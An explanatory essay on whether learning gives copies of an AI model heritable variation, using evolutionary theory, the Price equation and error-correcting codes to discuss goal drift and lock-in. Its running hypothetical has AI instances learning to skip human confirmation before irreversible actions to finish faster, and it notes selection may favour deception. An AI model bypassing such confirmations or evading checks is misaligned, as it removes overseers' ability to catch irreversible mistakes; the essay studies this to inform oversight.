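# Learning, memory and experience as sources of heritable variation in AI copies

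## What a copy is, and what makes a difference heritable

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. A computer can copy this file without error, so a developer can run thousands of copies at once, all identical at the start. The copies diverge as they work on different tasks for different people, because what a copy picks up can change how it behaves later. Some of these changes vanish when the copy stops running. Others may carry over to later copies, and then the population has what biologists call heritable variation, meaning differences between individuals that their descendants tend to share.

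The question matters most in scenarios where copies of one AI run much of a civilisation, because such a civilisation stays united only if the copies keep the same goals. *Weak point in most important century lock in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a largely digital society could stay stable for billions of years, because anyone who wanted stability could keep several copies of every important thing and use them to undo changes. Engineers already protect stored files in a related way with error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that a machine can detect and repair accidental changes.

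Such a code protects the stored weights but does nothing about a running copy that has learned, while working, to pursue something else. If later copies inherit what that copy learned, the population's goals can drift gradually away from the original's, even if no bit in the stored file is corrupted. The rollback that the forum post describes is broader, since it would undo changes of any cause, but somebody would first have to notice a learned change and count it as damage.

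### Checkpoints, instances and three ways to make more of them

People use "copy" to mean either a file or a running system. A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights at one moment. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own context, memory and any changes to its weights. Duplicates of a checkpoint are identical, but two instances started from the same checkpoint can behave quite differently after a week.

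Suppose a company starts 100 instances from one checkpoint and gives them office work, such as paying invoices. At first, every instance asks a person to confirm before it does anything it cannot undo. While working, ten of the 100 learn to skip this step because tasks finish sooner without waiting for an answer. An engineer who checks the original checkpoint will find nothing wrong with it.

There are five possible carriers for what the ten learned. The context is the input an instance is currently working from, such as the conversation, documents and the results of its own earlier steps. The memory store consists of notes or records that the instance keeps outside its weights and rereads later. The agent code is the program around the model that controls what the model receives and which tools it can use. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train separately and store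 apart from the main ones. The last carrier is the main weights themselves, which change when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further after its main training). The habit of skipping could come from one line in a notes file or from small changes to millions of weights, and the company might see the same behaviour either way.

Now the company wants more instances. It can make a fresh start, which is a new instance made from the checkpoint alone, without anything earlier instances learned. A fresh start asks for confirmation, as the first hundred did on their first day. Or the company can fork a running instance, making a new one that includes some or all of what the old one has learned. If it forks one of the ten, and the fork includes whichever carrier holds the habit, the new instance skips the confirmation step from its first task onward.

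The company can also use write-back, which means putting what an instance learned into a file from which later instances start. It might merge the notes of its fastest instances into a shared memory file, or fine-tune the checkpoint on records of their work. New instances can then have the habit without any forking.

Copies of an AI are therefore all the same when each is a fresh start, but not when they are forks, and much of the disagreement over AI copies comes from this difference. The claim that exact copying ends heritable variation is strongest when every new instance is a fresh start. The claim that learning restores this variation requires forks or write-back. Those who reply that the maker of the copies decides what passes on are pointing out that somebody chooses among these methods.

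Exact copying prevents copying errors from introducing new differences, but it also passes on existing differences more faithfully. A bit-perfect fork of an instance that skips confirmations, for example, will skip them too.

### When a difference counts as heritable

Biologists usually start from three conditions that *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) drew from Darwin's argument. First, individuals differ from one another. Second, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, so they differ in fitness. Third, fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' contributions to future generations correlate with their offspring's. The population evolves while all three conditions hold.

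Lewontin was explicit that the conditions require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture. Individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two bacterial strains that divide at different speeds are under selection even when they have more broth than they can use. On this account, a population of AI instances could meet the conditions if a company made more copies of the faster instances and the copies inherited whatever made those instances fast.

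Lewontin's first wording of his conditions for evolution requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is slightly too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. A later version of Lewontin's conditions requires only that offspring resemble their parents, and that relatives resemble each other more than unrelated individuals do. Godfrey-Smith considers this comparison the essential part, since parent and offspring can be quite unlike so long as they are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

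A freshly started AI copy is nearly identical to every instance that began from the same checkpoint. But it is no more like one of the ten that skip than like one of the ninety that ask, so by the comparative test, the difference between skipping and asking is not heritable.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI and replaces heredity with "retention". Hendrycks counts retention as satisfied if developers make each generation of AIs by copying earlier ones, or if earlier ones influence it in any way. That may be enough for Hendrycks's argument, which concerns a varied population of competing AI agents. It is too loose for copies of a single checkpoint, because fresh starts satisfy it without having any heritable differences.

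Godfrey-Smith measures heritability, the resemblance between parent and offspring, as the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's. The slope is Cov(z′, z)/Var(z), where z is the parent's value, z′ is the average value among its offspring, Cov is the covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) and Var is the variance (how widely the parents' values spread). This measure applies whether or not the trait is passed on through genes. For example, an instance could score 1 if it skips the confirmation and 0 if it asks. If every new instance is a full fork, the slope is one. If every new instance is a fresh start, and the instance it replaces counts as its parent, the slope is zero, because the parent's habit doesn't help predict the offspring's.

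Those values hold when the new instances start. Later measurements can mislead, because an instance that starts fresh in the same job may discover the same shortcut on its own. An observer who saw skipping return in each new batch of instances could easily mistake relearning for inheritance. The biologist John Endler's version of the conditions, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, deals with this problem by requiring a resemblance at least partly independent of a shared environment.

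Learned differences can count as variation even though, unlike mutations, they are not random, since an instance learns to skip for a reason. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random. Selection can work on directed variation, though it may then explain less of the outcome. He also does not treat artificial selection as a separate process, so his theory covers a company that picks which instances to copy, as it would a breeder.

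Boudry and Friederich are more cautious in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that populations meet them to varying degrees. They also object that Hendrycks leaves open whether variation among AIs would come from copying errors or from changes that designers make on purpose. The ten instances that skip confirmations acquired the habit in neither way.

### The Price equation

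Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith gives a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The wealthier ones tend to have more offspring, and wealth has a heritability of 0.74. The next generation nonetheless has exactly the same distribution of wealth, because offspring also tend to be poorer than their parents. Explaining this result requires accounting separately for who reproduces and for how offspring differ from their parents.

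George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that does so. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, which can be anything with a numerical value, such as height, wealth, or the 1 and 0 for skipping and asking. The bar marks an average, so z̄ is the population's average trait and Δz̄ is the change in that average from ancestors to descendants. An individual's fitness, w, measures how much it contributes to the descendant population, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. Δz, without the bar, is the average trait among one ancestor's descendants minus that ancestor's own trait. E is the average over all ancestors, so the second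 term averages these differences, giving more weight to ancestors with more descendants.

The derivation is short. Let q be the share of the population that one type makes up, and q′ the share of the descendants that come from that type, so that q′ = qw/w̄. The average trait goes from Σqz to Σq′z′, where Σ means a sum over all types. Adding and subtracting Σq′z splits the change in two:

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

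The first sum is the effect of some types leaving more descendants than others. The second is the effect of descendants differing from their own ancestors. Substituting qw/w̄ for q′ turns the sums into the two terms of Price's equation.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls these terms selection and transmission. In Brandon's example, the average fitness is 1, the selection term is about 0.11 and the transmission term is about −0.11, so they cancel and the average trait value does not change.

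Frank stresses that the second term covers every influence other than selection, even lightning strikes. Learning is one of these influences. According to *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, the equation applies to any mode of transmission, whether genetic, learned or cultural.

The balance between the two terms depends on how new instances are made. If every new instance is a full fork, parent and offspring match, so Δz is zero and selection accounts for all of the change. If every new instance is a fresh start, the descendants of the ten go back to asking. The transmission term then cancels the gain from selection and also removes the habit's original share, however strongly the company favoured the faster instances.

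With write-back, the average can rise without any selection, so the goals of a population of AI copies can drift without differences in reproduction. Suppose the company writes the habit into the file from which all new instances start, and each of the old hundred has exactly one successor. The selection term is zero because all of them have the same number of descendants. But the successors of the ninety that asked now skip, so Δz is positive for them and the average rises.

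The equation doesn't predict what a real population will do, because it is true by definition of its terms. Critics have called it empty for that reason. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner replies that the remark is very useful to a child learning the game, and that the equation likewise defines selection. Frank notes that the equation also can't be used to follow a population through many rounds without added assumptions about what happens in each. For AI copies, those assumptions would have to come from evidence about which instances people copy and what the copies carry over.

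### Lamarckian inheritance and the germ-cell barrier

Lamarckian inheritance is the passing on of traits that a parent acquired during its life. Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck held that changes from the use or disuse of body parts could pass to offspring, a common view throughout the nineteenth century (Bline, Le Goff and Allard, 2020, *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?*). Darwin's hypothesis of inheritance also allowed for such inheritance. He proposed that all the body's cells release particles, which he named gemmules, that collect in the sexual organs.

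August Weismann rejected the idea that changes acquired during life are inherited in an 1893 book. In his theory, a developing animal keeps a complete set of hereditary material in its germ cells, the line of cells that leads to eggs and sperm. The other cells of the body receive only parts of this material and can never rebuild the whole, so a change in a muscle cannot be passed to the next generation. Other biologists rejected nearly all the mechanisms Weismann proposed but kept his conclusion, now called the Weismann barrier, that hereditary information passes from germ cells to the body but not back.

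Researchers disagree about how strict the barrier is. There is some evidence that it leaks in worms. *An intergenerational lipid memory of the social environment in C. elegans* reports that *C. elegans* parents can pass on effects of their surroundings by routes other than DNA sequence. Bline and colleagues would abandon the concept of a barrier altogether. They cite, among other reasons, experiments in which researchers took RNA fragments from the sperm of mice on a high-fat diet and injected them into fertilised eggs, and the offspring developed metabolic problems.

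Bird (2024), in *Transgenerational epigenetic inheritance*, finds the evidence for many such effects inconclusive, especially in mammals. *Epigenetic regulation in early embryogenesis* describes how mammals clear most of the chemical marks on their DNA while forming germ cells and during early development, though some regions escape. Even if the mouse experiments do show inheritance, they concern a change in metabolism, which is very different from a skill that a parent learned.

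Weismann supposed that the earliest single-celled organisms lacked this barrier. He thought their hereditary units lay scattered through the whole cell, so a change in any part of it could be passed on when the cell divided. A fork is much like that division, because the running instance becomes two and both keep its acquired changes. A fresh start is closer to the later arrangement, in which each new individual grows from a protected reserve. Write-back breaks the barrier, since it alters the reserve to match what one instance learned. Unlike an animal, a company can choose a different arrangement for each new instance it starts.

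In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) recommended strict copying fidelity to prevent replicators from evolving. They also warned that a replicator becomes less safe when it can learn from a wider range of sources or pass more versatile memory stores to its offspring.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has worried about a manufacturing defect in a machine's lever arm that does not break the arm but is reproduced in every arm the machine builds with it. Later machines would then inherit a difference that is not in their instructions, even though the instructions are intact. A notes file that each AI instance hands to its successor could pass on differences in the same way, and checking the weights would not reveal them.

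## The case that exact copying leaves nothing to inherit

When a computer copies a model's weights without error and every new instance starts fresh, no instance has anything of its own to pass on, so selection among the instances has no lasting effect.

This argument is older than current AI models. It comes from a debate about nanotechnology, in which people worried that self-replicating machines might evolve beyond human control.

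### What cumulative selection needs

Perry Metzger expected natural selection to continue indefinitely and claimed that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that this leaves out how much pressure there is. A little selection is easy to find, but a complex adaptation requires a great deal of selection sustained over a very long time.

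In biology, a new mutation with a 3% reproductive advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, because most mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. Yudkowsky estimates that such a gene takes 768 generations to spread. Evolution can add another gene that depends on the first only after the first has spread, so the first must be copied accurately until then. DNA copying is accurate enough for this, with only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation.

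He ends with seven conditions for building complex adaptations. Entities must replicate, and they must differ substantially both in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. Those characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and descendants must closely resemble even their distant ancestors. Newly born individuals must often make up a large share of the breeding population. All of this must remain true through many iterations.

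Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies, but the new companies don't resemble their parents closely enough for selection to accumulate. Much of a corporation's character comes from a few senior people, whom nobody can duplicate. If its great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection from more than four generations back has no lasting effect. Yudkowsky compares bankruptcy to the death of stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible in the night sky, but their deaths don't make later stars last longer. Similarly, when a company shuts down its worst AI instances and replaces them with fresh starts, the effects of selection don't accumulate from one round to the next.

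Self-copying nanodevices are a harder case, because they could pass on digital instructions accurately for thousands of generations. But they would lack variation. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggested encrypting each device's instructions so that one flipped bit would scramble the entire decrypted text, leaving the device unable to build a slightly different one. An assembly mistake would not be inherited either, because the faulty device would still pass on a perfect copy of the original instructions.

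The selection term in the Price equation is a covariance, so it depends on how much the devices differ as well as on how well a trait predicts reproduction. A trait could predict reproduction perfectly and still have almost no effect if all the devices were nearly identical.

Yudkowsky admits one exception, an assembly defect that reproduces itself, like the one in the lever arm. He calls it a prion, after the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. He imagines a prion that lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one part in a hundred million. After a hundred doublings, enough to turn one device into about 10³⁰, the faster line would have gained less than one part in a million on the others. By then the devices would have run out of material, and there would be few further generations unless frequent deaths freed some up.

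Only part of this argument applies to AI copies. Starting a new instance uses up no scarce atoms, and a company might start and stop thousands in a day, so a shortage of generations won't prevent evolution. Differences in reproduction can also be large, because the company could make a thousand copies of one instance and none of another. For AI, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the copies have no heritable differences.

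### Designing replicators that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle use the same reasoning to advise engineers. They distinguish units of selection, which multiply and produce offspring like themselves, from units of evolution, whose inheritance is also slightly inexact. A population of exact copiers can contain only the types it started with. Selection may change the proportions of those types, but only until one type has replaced the others.

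The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-replicating machine that he wanted to be able to evolve into something more complicated. Freitas and Merkle would reverse his choices for a replicator meant to stay the same. Von Neumann preferred instructions that list the steps of construction, like a recipe. Changing an early step can alter the whole machine, while changing a late one makes a small adjustment, so mutations come in many sizes and leave more room for evolution than a blueprint of the parts and how they fit together would. His machine was also a universal constructor, able to build far more than copies of itself, and a replicator that isn't meant to evolve can do without that ability. Freitas and Merkle cite K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who thought that a self-replicating system capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal."

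Their other safeguard is to make the design brittle, so that small changes reliably break it. Living things tolerate many small changes because they descend from a long series of survivable ones. An engineered mechanism can be much more fragile, and a checksum can make it more fragile still. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and changing the file almost always changes the number. Freitas and Merkle would have a replicator check its own instructions this way before copying them. If the number were wrong, the machine would stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself.

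Model weights are probably not brittle without such a check. Training produces them through many small adjustments, much as evolution produces organisms. Formation Research, an organisation that studies how AI could fix a society's values in place, points out that developers sometimes add random noise to the weights during training to make a model more robust. A model with a few altered weights may therefore keep working, and someone could copy it again without noticing the change. An engineer who wants AI copies to be brittle has to add the checksum or encryption.

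How far copies can drift also depends on what the engineer compares them with. Freitas and Merkle report a scheme that measures a copy's distance from its immediate parent separately from its distance from the first ancestor. If each copy only has to be within some distance D of its parent, a line of copies can move any distance from the original in small steps, but requiring each copy to be within D of the original prevents this. For AI weights, that means requiring every copy to match the original checkpoint's checksum, which sets D to zero.

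### How error-correcting codes work

A checksum can detect damage but can't repair it. The simplest way to make repair possible is to store everything several times. A machine might keep three copies of each bit and, whenever it reads the bit, use the value that appears at least twice. If each copy flips independently with a small probability p, this method fails only when two or more copies flip, which happens with probability about 3p². Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that the chance of random damage changing the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

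Tripling the storage is wasteful, however, because better codes can correct errors with much less. One of the simplest is the Hamming (7,4) code, which stores four bits of data with three parity bits. Each parity bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed parity checks identifies it, and the machine flips it back.

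More generally, a code allows only some strings of bits as valid. If any two valid strings differ in at least 2e + 1 places, the machine can repair up to e errors, because the damaged string is still closer to the right one than to any other valid one. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben describe a spacecraft standard that includes a Reed–Solomon code, which works on blocks of bits called symbols. The code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, which increases storage by about 14%, and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in each resulting block of 255.

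Error correction can work with surprisingly little extra data. Under the noisy-channel theorem, which the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948, adding a fixed percentage to the length of a sufficiently long message can make the chance of error as small as desired. If 1% of bits flip at random, the theoretical minimum is about 9% extra length. Storing each bit three times would add 200% and still leave about three errors in every 10,000 bits. The theorem doesn't provide a way to construct such efficient codes, but according to *AGI and Lock-in*, the best codes today come close to the theoretical minimum.

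### A model with a trillion weights

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has 10¹² weights stored at 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in total. If copying flips one bit in every 10¹⁵ and nothing corrects the errors, about one copy in 60 will contain an error. Ellery and Eiben call an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ desirable for self-replicating machines and say that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹, each copy would have about 16,000 flipped bits.

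Whether these errors are heritable depends on which file people copy. If every copy comes from one master file, an error stays in the copy where it happened. If people always copy the most recent copy, errors accumulate, and after about 43 rounds the file has only an even chance of being intact.

A three-way majority vote cuts the chance of an error at any one bit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³⁰, and the expected number of errors per copy to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The file would then have to go through more than 10¹⁶ successive rounds of copying before its chance of being intact fell to one half. Even if the error rate per bit before voting were 10⁻⁹, about one copy in 20,000 would contain an error after voting.

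A 256-bit checksum catches nearly all the remaining copying errors. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a randomly corrupted file has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the right one by accident. A machine that finds a mismatch can discard the file and copy the master again. With this check, random copying errors are no longer a realistic source of differences between AI copies.

The figure applies only to random corruption. Someone who changes the weights on purpose can also replace the reference checksum with one calculated from the new file, and every later copy will then pass the check.

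### Error-corrected computation and a billion years of storage

Correct weights are of little use if the hardware makes mistakes when running them. One way to keep errors from building up over a long series of steps is to divide the computation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware and pass on the most common result. Ordinary hardware is so reliable that this is rarely necessary today, though some especially important applications use it.

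The amount of repetition needed to correct errors grows slowly with the length of a computation. Suppose that running each operation n times reduces its chance of a wrong result to about e⁻ᶜⁿ, where c is a constant. For a computation of w operations, the chance of any failure is then at most w times that. To keep this total fixed as w grows, n has to grow in proportion to log w, so the corrected computation takes on the order of w log w operations instead of w. Going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles log w, so each operation needs roughly twice as much repetition. *AGI and Lock-in* credits von Neumann and the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger with this result and adds that later schemes improve on it.

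Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use these methods to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would let an institution preserve its values for millions of years or more. An online reader objected that errors would eventually get through any amount of redundancy, and asked how much redundancy a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would need to survive a billion years.

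Finnveden based his estimate on a published failure rate for computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which he considered pessimistic for storage designed to last. In his scheme, the machine keeps N copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value. With one copy, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three, almost every bit survives, but the petabyte would still contain a million errors or more. With five, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without error.

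The daily reset stops separate errors from accumulating until they outnumber the correct copies. It also requires somebody to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware for a billion years. Finnveden thought a hard drive left alone for that long would face a different problem, since an error-correcting code can't help once the whole drive has lost its magnetism.

Voting also works only if errors are mostly independent. An earthquake can destroy all five copies of a bit if they are on the same drive. Finnveden therefore considered storing the data at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and assumed that people would repair any loss within a day. The chance that at least one site is always working over a billion years is then about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for each petabyte protected. That would be expensive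 for all of a civilisation's data, but cheap for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

These numbers depend on rough assumptions, especially about maintenance and independent failures. Their precise values matter less than how quickly the risk falls with each added copy. Going from three copies to five reduced the errors from a million to probably none. Formation Research accepts the argument and considers this stability dangerous if the preserved values are bad. It proposes adding random noise to the weights of an AI that has entrenched itself in power, though this would probably make the AI worse at everything else too.

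### When one mutation is enough

Yudkowsky's essay is about complex adaptations, which need many rounds of selection. A commenter accepted his conditions but pointed out that important changes can be simple, requiring only one mutation and one round of selection. Suppose a population of nanobots replicates until a separate circuit stops them. A mutation in one nanobot's code leaves its offspring without a working circuit. These offspring keep replicating after all the others stop, and soon vastly outnumber them.

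Ellery and Eiben planned self-replicating machines that would build infrastructure on the Moon. Each machine would make two more, for a total of about two million after 13 generations. If one line lost its generation limit, it would triple with each further generation until materials ran out. An AI counterpart to the stopping circuit might be a rule in an instance's code against starting further instances.

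Error correction answers the objection well for random changes to stored instructions. Suppose that flipping any one of 1,000 bits would disable the limit. At an uncorrected error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, this would happen in one copy out of a trillion. A three-way vote reduces the probability to about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ per copy, before any checksum. Ellery and Eiben would protect the limit this way, by keeping several copies of a generation counter and taking a majority vote among them. They compare the counter to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.

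They do not claim this makes evolution impossible. Because the error rate never reaches zero, this could be read as slowing evolution without halting it, and they leave that reading open. But if the counter works, the population will stop growing before such an error becomes likely.

A prion is harder to rule out. Yudkowsky dismissed prions because he expected them to have only a tiny effect on reproduction, as with the device that saves a hundred-thousandth of a second. But an assembly defect that disabled the stopping circuit would have an enormous effect. Error-correcting the instructions would not prevent such a defect, so engineers would also have to inspect the finished machines.

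The commenter's other example needs no mutation. The economist Robin Hanson has described space colonists who use up resources as fast as they can in order to expand. If a few such colonists exist at the start, they will eventually dominate the frontier, even if none of them changes. The same could happen with exact copies of AI if a company began with several different checkpoints. The claim that nothing is left to inherit therefore requires a single original as well as exact copying.

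### Stored bits and correct execution

Within those limits, the position is strong. *AGI and Lock-in* applies it to something like disease in an AI civilisation. Biological diseases evolve because errors in copying DNA or RNA produce new variants, whereas error correction could almost eliminate such errors in AI systems. The systems would still vary somewhat because they received different inputs, but the paper predicts that this variation would be small and suggests that testing and frequent resets could reduce it.

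They also say that error correction guarantees the correct storage of data and execution of programs. They accept that an AI system's goals might still shift as it learns, even if the hardware makes no mistakes.

Running each instance on three machines and comparing their outputs would not reveal a learned habit such as skipping confirmations, because machines running the same program on the same inputs will produce the same output. An instance can write in its notes that it can skip the confirmation step without any hardware fault, and an error-correcting code will protect that note as reliably as it protects the weights.

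## The case that learning supplies what exact copying removes

*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that error correction does not prevent unpredictable changes that result from processing data correctly. An AI pursuing a goal in the real world must change in some ways, because it has to learn many detailed facts and adjust its rules of thumb to new problems and local conditions.

Whether these changes affect an AI's goals depends partly on how it stores those goals. If designers can keep them separate from the rest of the AI's thinking, for instance as a formula that scores every outcome, the AI could learn new facts without its goals changing. Human values, by contrast, seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and rules of thumb, so experience that changes those can change the values too. Goals also rely on concepts that can shift with learning. An AI with the job of preserving democracy may come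 to understand the word differently as it learns, and so pursue something else while its written goal stays the same. *AGI and Lock-in* says such drift would plausibly be exceptionally rare, but does not claim to rule it out.

The case that learning restores heritable variation starts from this gap. It has six steps, two of which are conclusions:

1. To be useful, an instance has to learn while it works.
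2. Different instances learn different things.
3. Later instances receive some of what the earlier ones they come from have learned.
4. So the population has heritable variation, even if no machine has ever miscopied a bit.
5. Some of what an instance learns affects how many later instances come from it.
6. So selection can act on learned differences.

Instances almost certainly have to learn, and they almost certainly learn different things. People disagree about how much of that learning later instances receive, because whoever starts them can leave it out, and about how strongly learning affects which instances people copy. However, heritable variation doesn't require selection. If a company forks each of its 100 office instances once, the ten that skip confirmations and the ninety that ask for them will all have descendants like themselves, and the proportions will stay the same.

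### Why an error-correcting code cannot help

An error-correcting code protects whatever message someone stores with it. The Hamming (7,4) code, for example, protects all 16 possible strings of four bits equally well. Suppose one of the four bits records whether an instance asks for confirmation (1) or skips it (0). If a fault flips this bit from 1 to 0, the parity bits no longer match, and the machine changes it back. But if the instance learns to skip confirmation and saves a 0, the machine calculates new parity bits to match. The code then protects the 0, so if a fault flips it to 1, the machine changes it back to 0.

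A learned change and a random fault can turn the same 1 into the same 0, so a better error-correcting code could not tell them apart. Someone would have to know how the change came about or judge whether it is a good one.

A checksum of the original checkpoint would detect any change to the weights, learned or otherwise, but it wouldn't show whether the change was wanted. If the company fine-tunes its model on new tax rules, the checksum won't match, just as it wouldn't if the fine-tuning had taught the model to skip confirmations. The company then has to either reject all changes to the weights or accept the new file and calculate a new checksum.

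### Exact copies of what an instance has learned

People usually pass on only part of what they know. A clerk who trains a replacement will leave some things out, and the replacement will misunderstand others. But a fork of an AI instance can receive everything the original has learned.

In a simple model, each new instance takes on its parent's habit, either asking or skipping, but has a chance ε of ending up with the other one. If z is 1 for a parent that skips and 0 for one that asks, the expected value for its offspring is ε + (1 − 2ε)z. The slope of this line, which is Godfrey-Smith's measure of heritability, is 1 − 2ε. Between the first instances and their descendants n generations later, the slope is (1 − 2ε)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of error, it is 0.9 after one generation, about 0.35 after ten and about 0.005 after fifty. With exact copying, ε is 0 and the slope stays at 1.

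Yudkowsky thought that corporations could not evolve complex adaptations because they hardly resemble their distant ancestors. Exact copying removes that obstacle for whatever an AI instance has learned by the time someone forks it. Real lines of instances would still change because each fork keeps learning, which the model leaves out.

*Darwin Among the Machines*, an essay on the website Edge, makes a related distinction between replication, which produces an exact copy, and reproduction, which produces a similar one. Genes replicate, but organisms only reproduce, because each new organism develops from inherited instructions. If organisms copied themselves directly, without such instructions, their offspring would inherit traits their parents had acquired, and evolution would be Lamarckian. A full fork copies an AI instance directly.

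### Why instances learn, and why they learn different things

An instance can learn without any change to its weights. For example, an instance that pays invoices needs to find out which suppliers the company trusts and which bills it has already paid, and it may keep this information in its context or notes. The company can limit how much builds up by resetting instances after short tasks. But *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that AI systems can't act competently in the world if every one of them is constantly reset.

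An institution could remove most of its AIs' need to learn by halting technological and social progress, because the AIs would then seldom meet anything new. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as an extreme option that could leave a civilisation unable to escape Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Instances learn different things mainly because they do different work, but people also have reasons to want variety. Hendrycks expects individuals, armies and corporations to adapt general models to their own needs. A group of varied systems also tends to make more accurate decisions than a single system and is less likely to fail all at once, just as one disease is less likely to wipe out a field planted with several kinds of seed. People would introduce most of these differences on purpose, and each version would then learn different things in its own job.

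Instances that do the same work may instead all learn the same thing, which could be worse for the company. If all 100 learned to skip confirmations, there would be no variation in the habit. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests removing random drift by having many AIs with slightly different backgrounds judge a decision independently, then following the majority. A vote would fail here because every instance would agree. If the company then wrote the habit back into the checkpoint, later instances would have it too. So even if AI copies can't evolve, they may still change.

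### Routes from one instance to the next

Hendrycks describes several ways later AIs could come to resemble earlier ones. Developers can modify an existing AI, as Google does with each new version of its Chrome browser. AIs might design their own successors or create the data that trains them. Later AIs could also imitate earlier ones, so that behaviour passes between them as ideas pass between people, without anyone copying a file. According to Hendrycks, even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones, because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments.

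Of these routes, imitation can pass on differences between instances of the same checkpoint if the new AI learns from particular instances. For example, the company might train it on records from the ten instances that skip.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve by Darwinian selection. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute explains that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, so they would not have to wait for useful random mutations, as living things mostly do.

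*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes Lamarckian inheritance in AI as writing learned improvements back into a form that later systems inherit. Adapters make this easier because people can add them to other instances. Developers can also merge the weights of several models into one, so a new AI could inherit from more than one parent.

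Müller and colleagues also expect AIs to take useful code from unrelated systems. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, without having to wait for the right mutations. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* summarises the idea, a large language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them. Müller and colleagues also compare this with cancer, which can exploit developmental programs already present in its host's genome.

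Borrowing makes it harder to trace a habit by descent. If one of the ten office instances put its shortcut into a public code library, instances of a different model might start skipping confirmations too. A company that inspected only the descendants of the ten would miss those instances.

Adapters and merges can increase or decrease the heritable variation in a population, depending on how widely people share them. If the company gives every instance the same adapter, they all change together. The adapter creates heritable differences only if some instances and their descendants have it while others don't.

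Even ordinary training on human text resembles Lamarckian inheritance in one respect. *Instrumental succession*, a paper published in August 2026, points out that the words and phrases people use most often appear most often in the training text, so habits that people acquired become part of the model. The habits of AI instances could enter later models the same way if those models train on text the instances wrote. A single instance would probably contribute very little unless someone selected its work for training.

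### When learning affects which instances people copy

An AI's fitness, in Hendrycks's sense, is how widely it spreads. Being useful can help it spread, but so can merely appearing useful. The ten instances that skip confirmations finish more tasks per hour, so even if they have no desire to be copied, a manager who looks only at speed may fork them many times before one makes an expensive mistake.

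How strongly learning affects copying depends on who controls the copying. Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. They expect the ecosystem scenario to be more dangerous because it favours anything that helps an AI spread, including deception.

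Part of the evidence offered for this case comes from Tierra, a digital ecosystem that the biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Self-copying programs competed in it for memory and processor time, with no set goal. Some became parasites, which skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Hosts then evolved resistance. Tierra shows what selection can do once programs have heritable differences. But its programs varied through random changes to their code, so it provides no evidence that AI instances pass on what they learn.

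Müller and colleagues acknowledged that, when they wrote, self-improving AI was still largely confined to isolated test environments. The philosopher Maarten Boudry nonetheless thinks they overstate how close the danger is. They deny this in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

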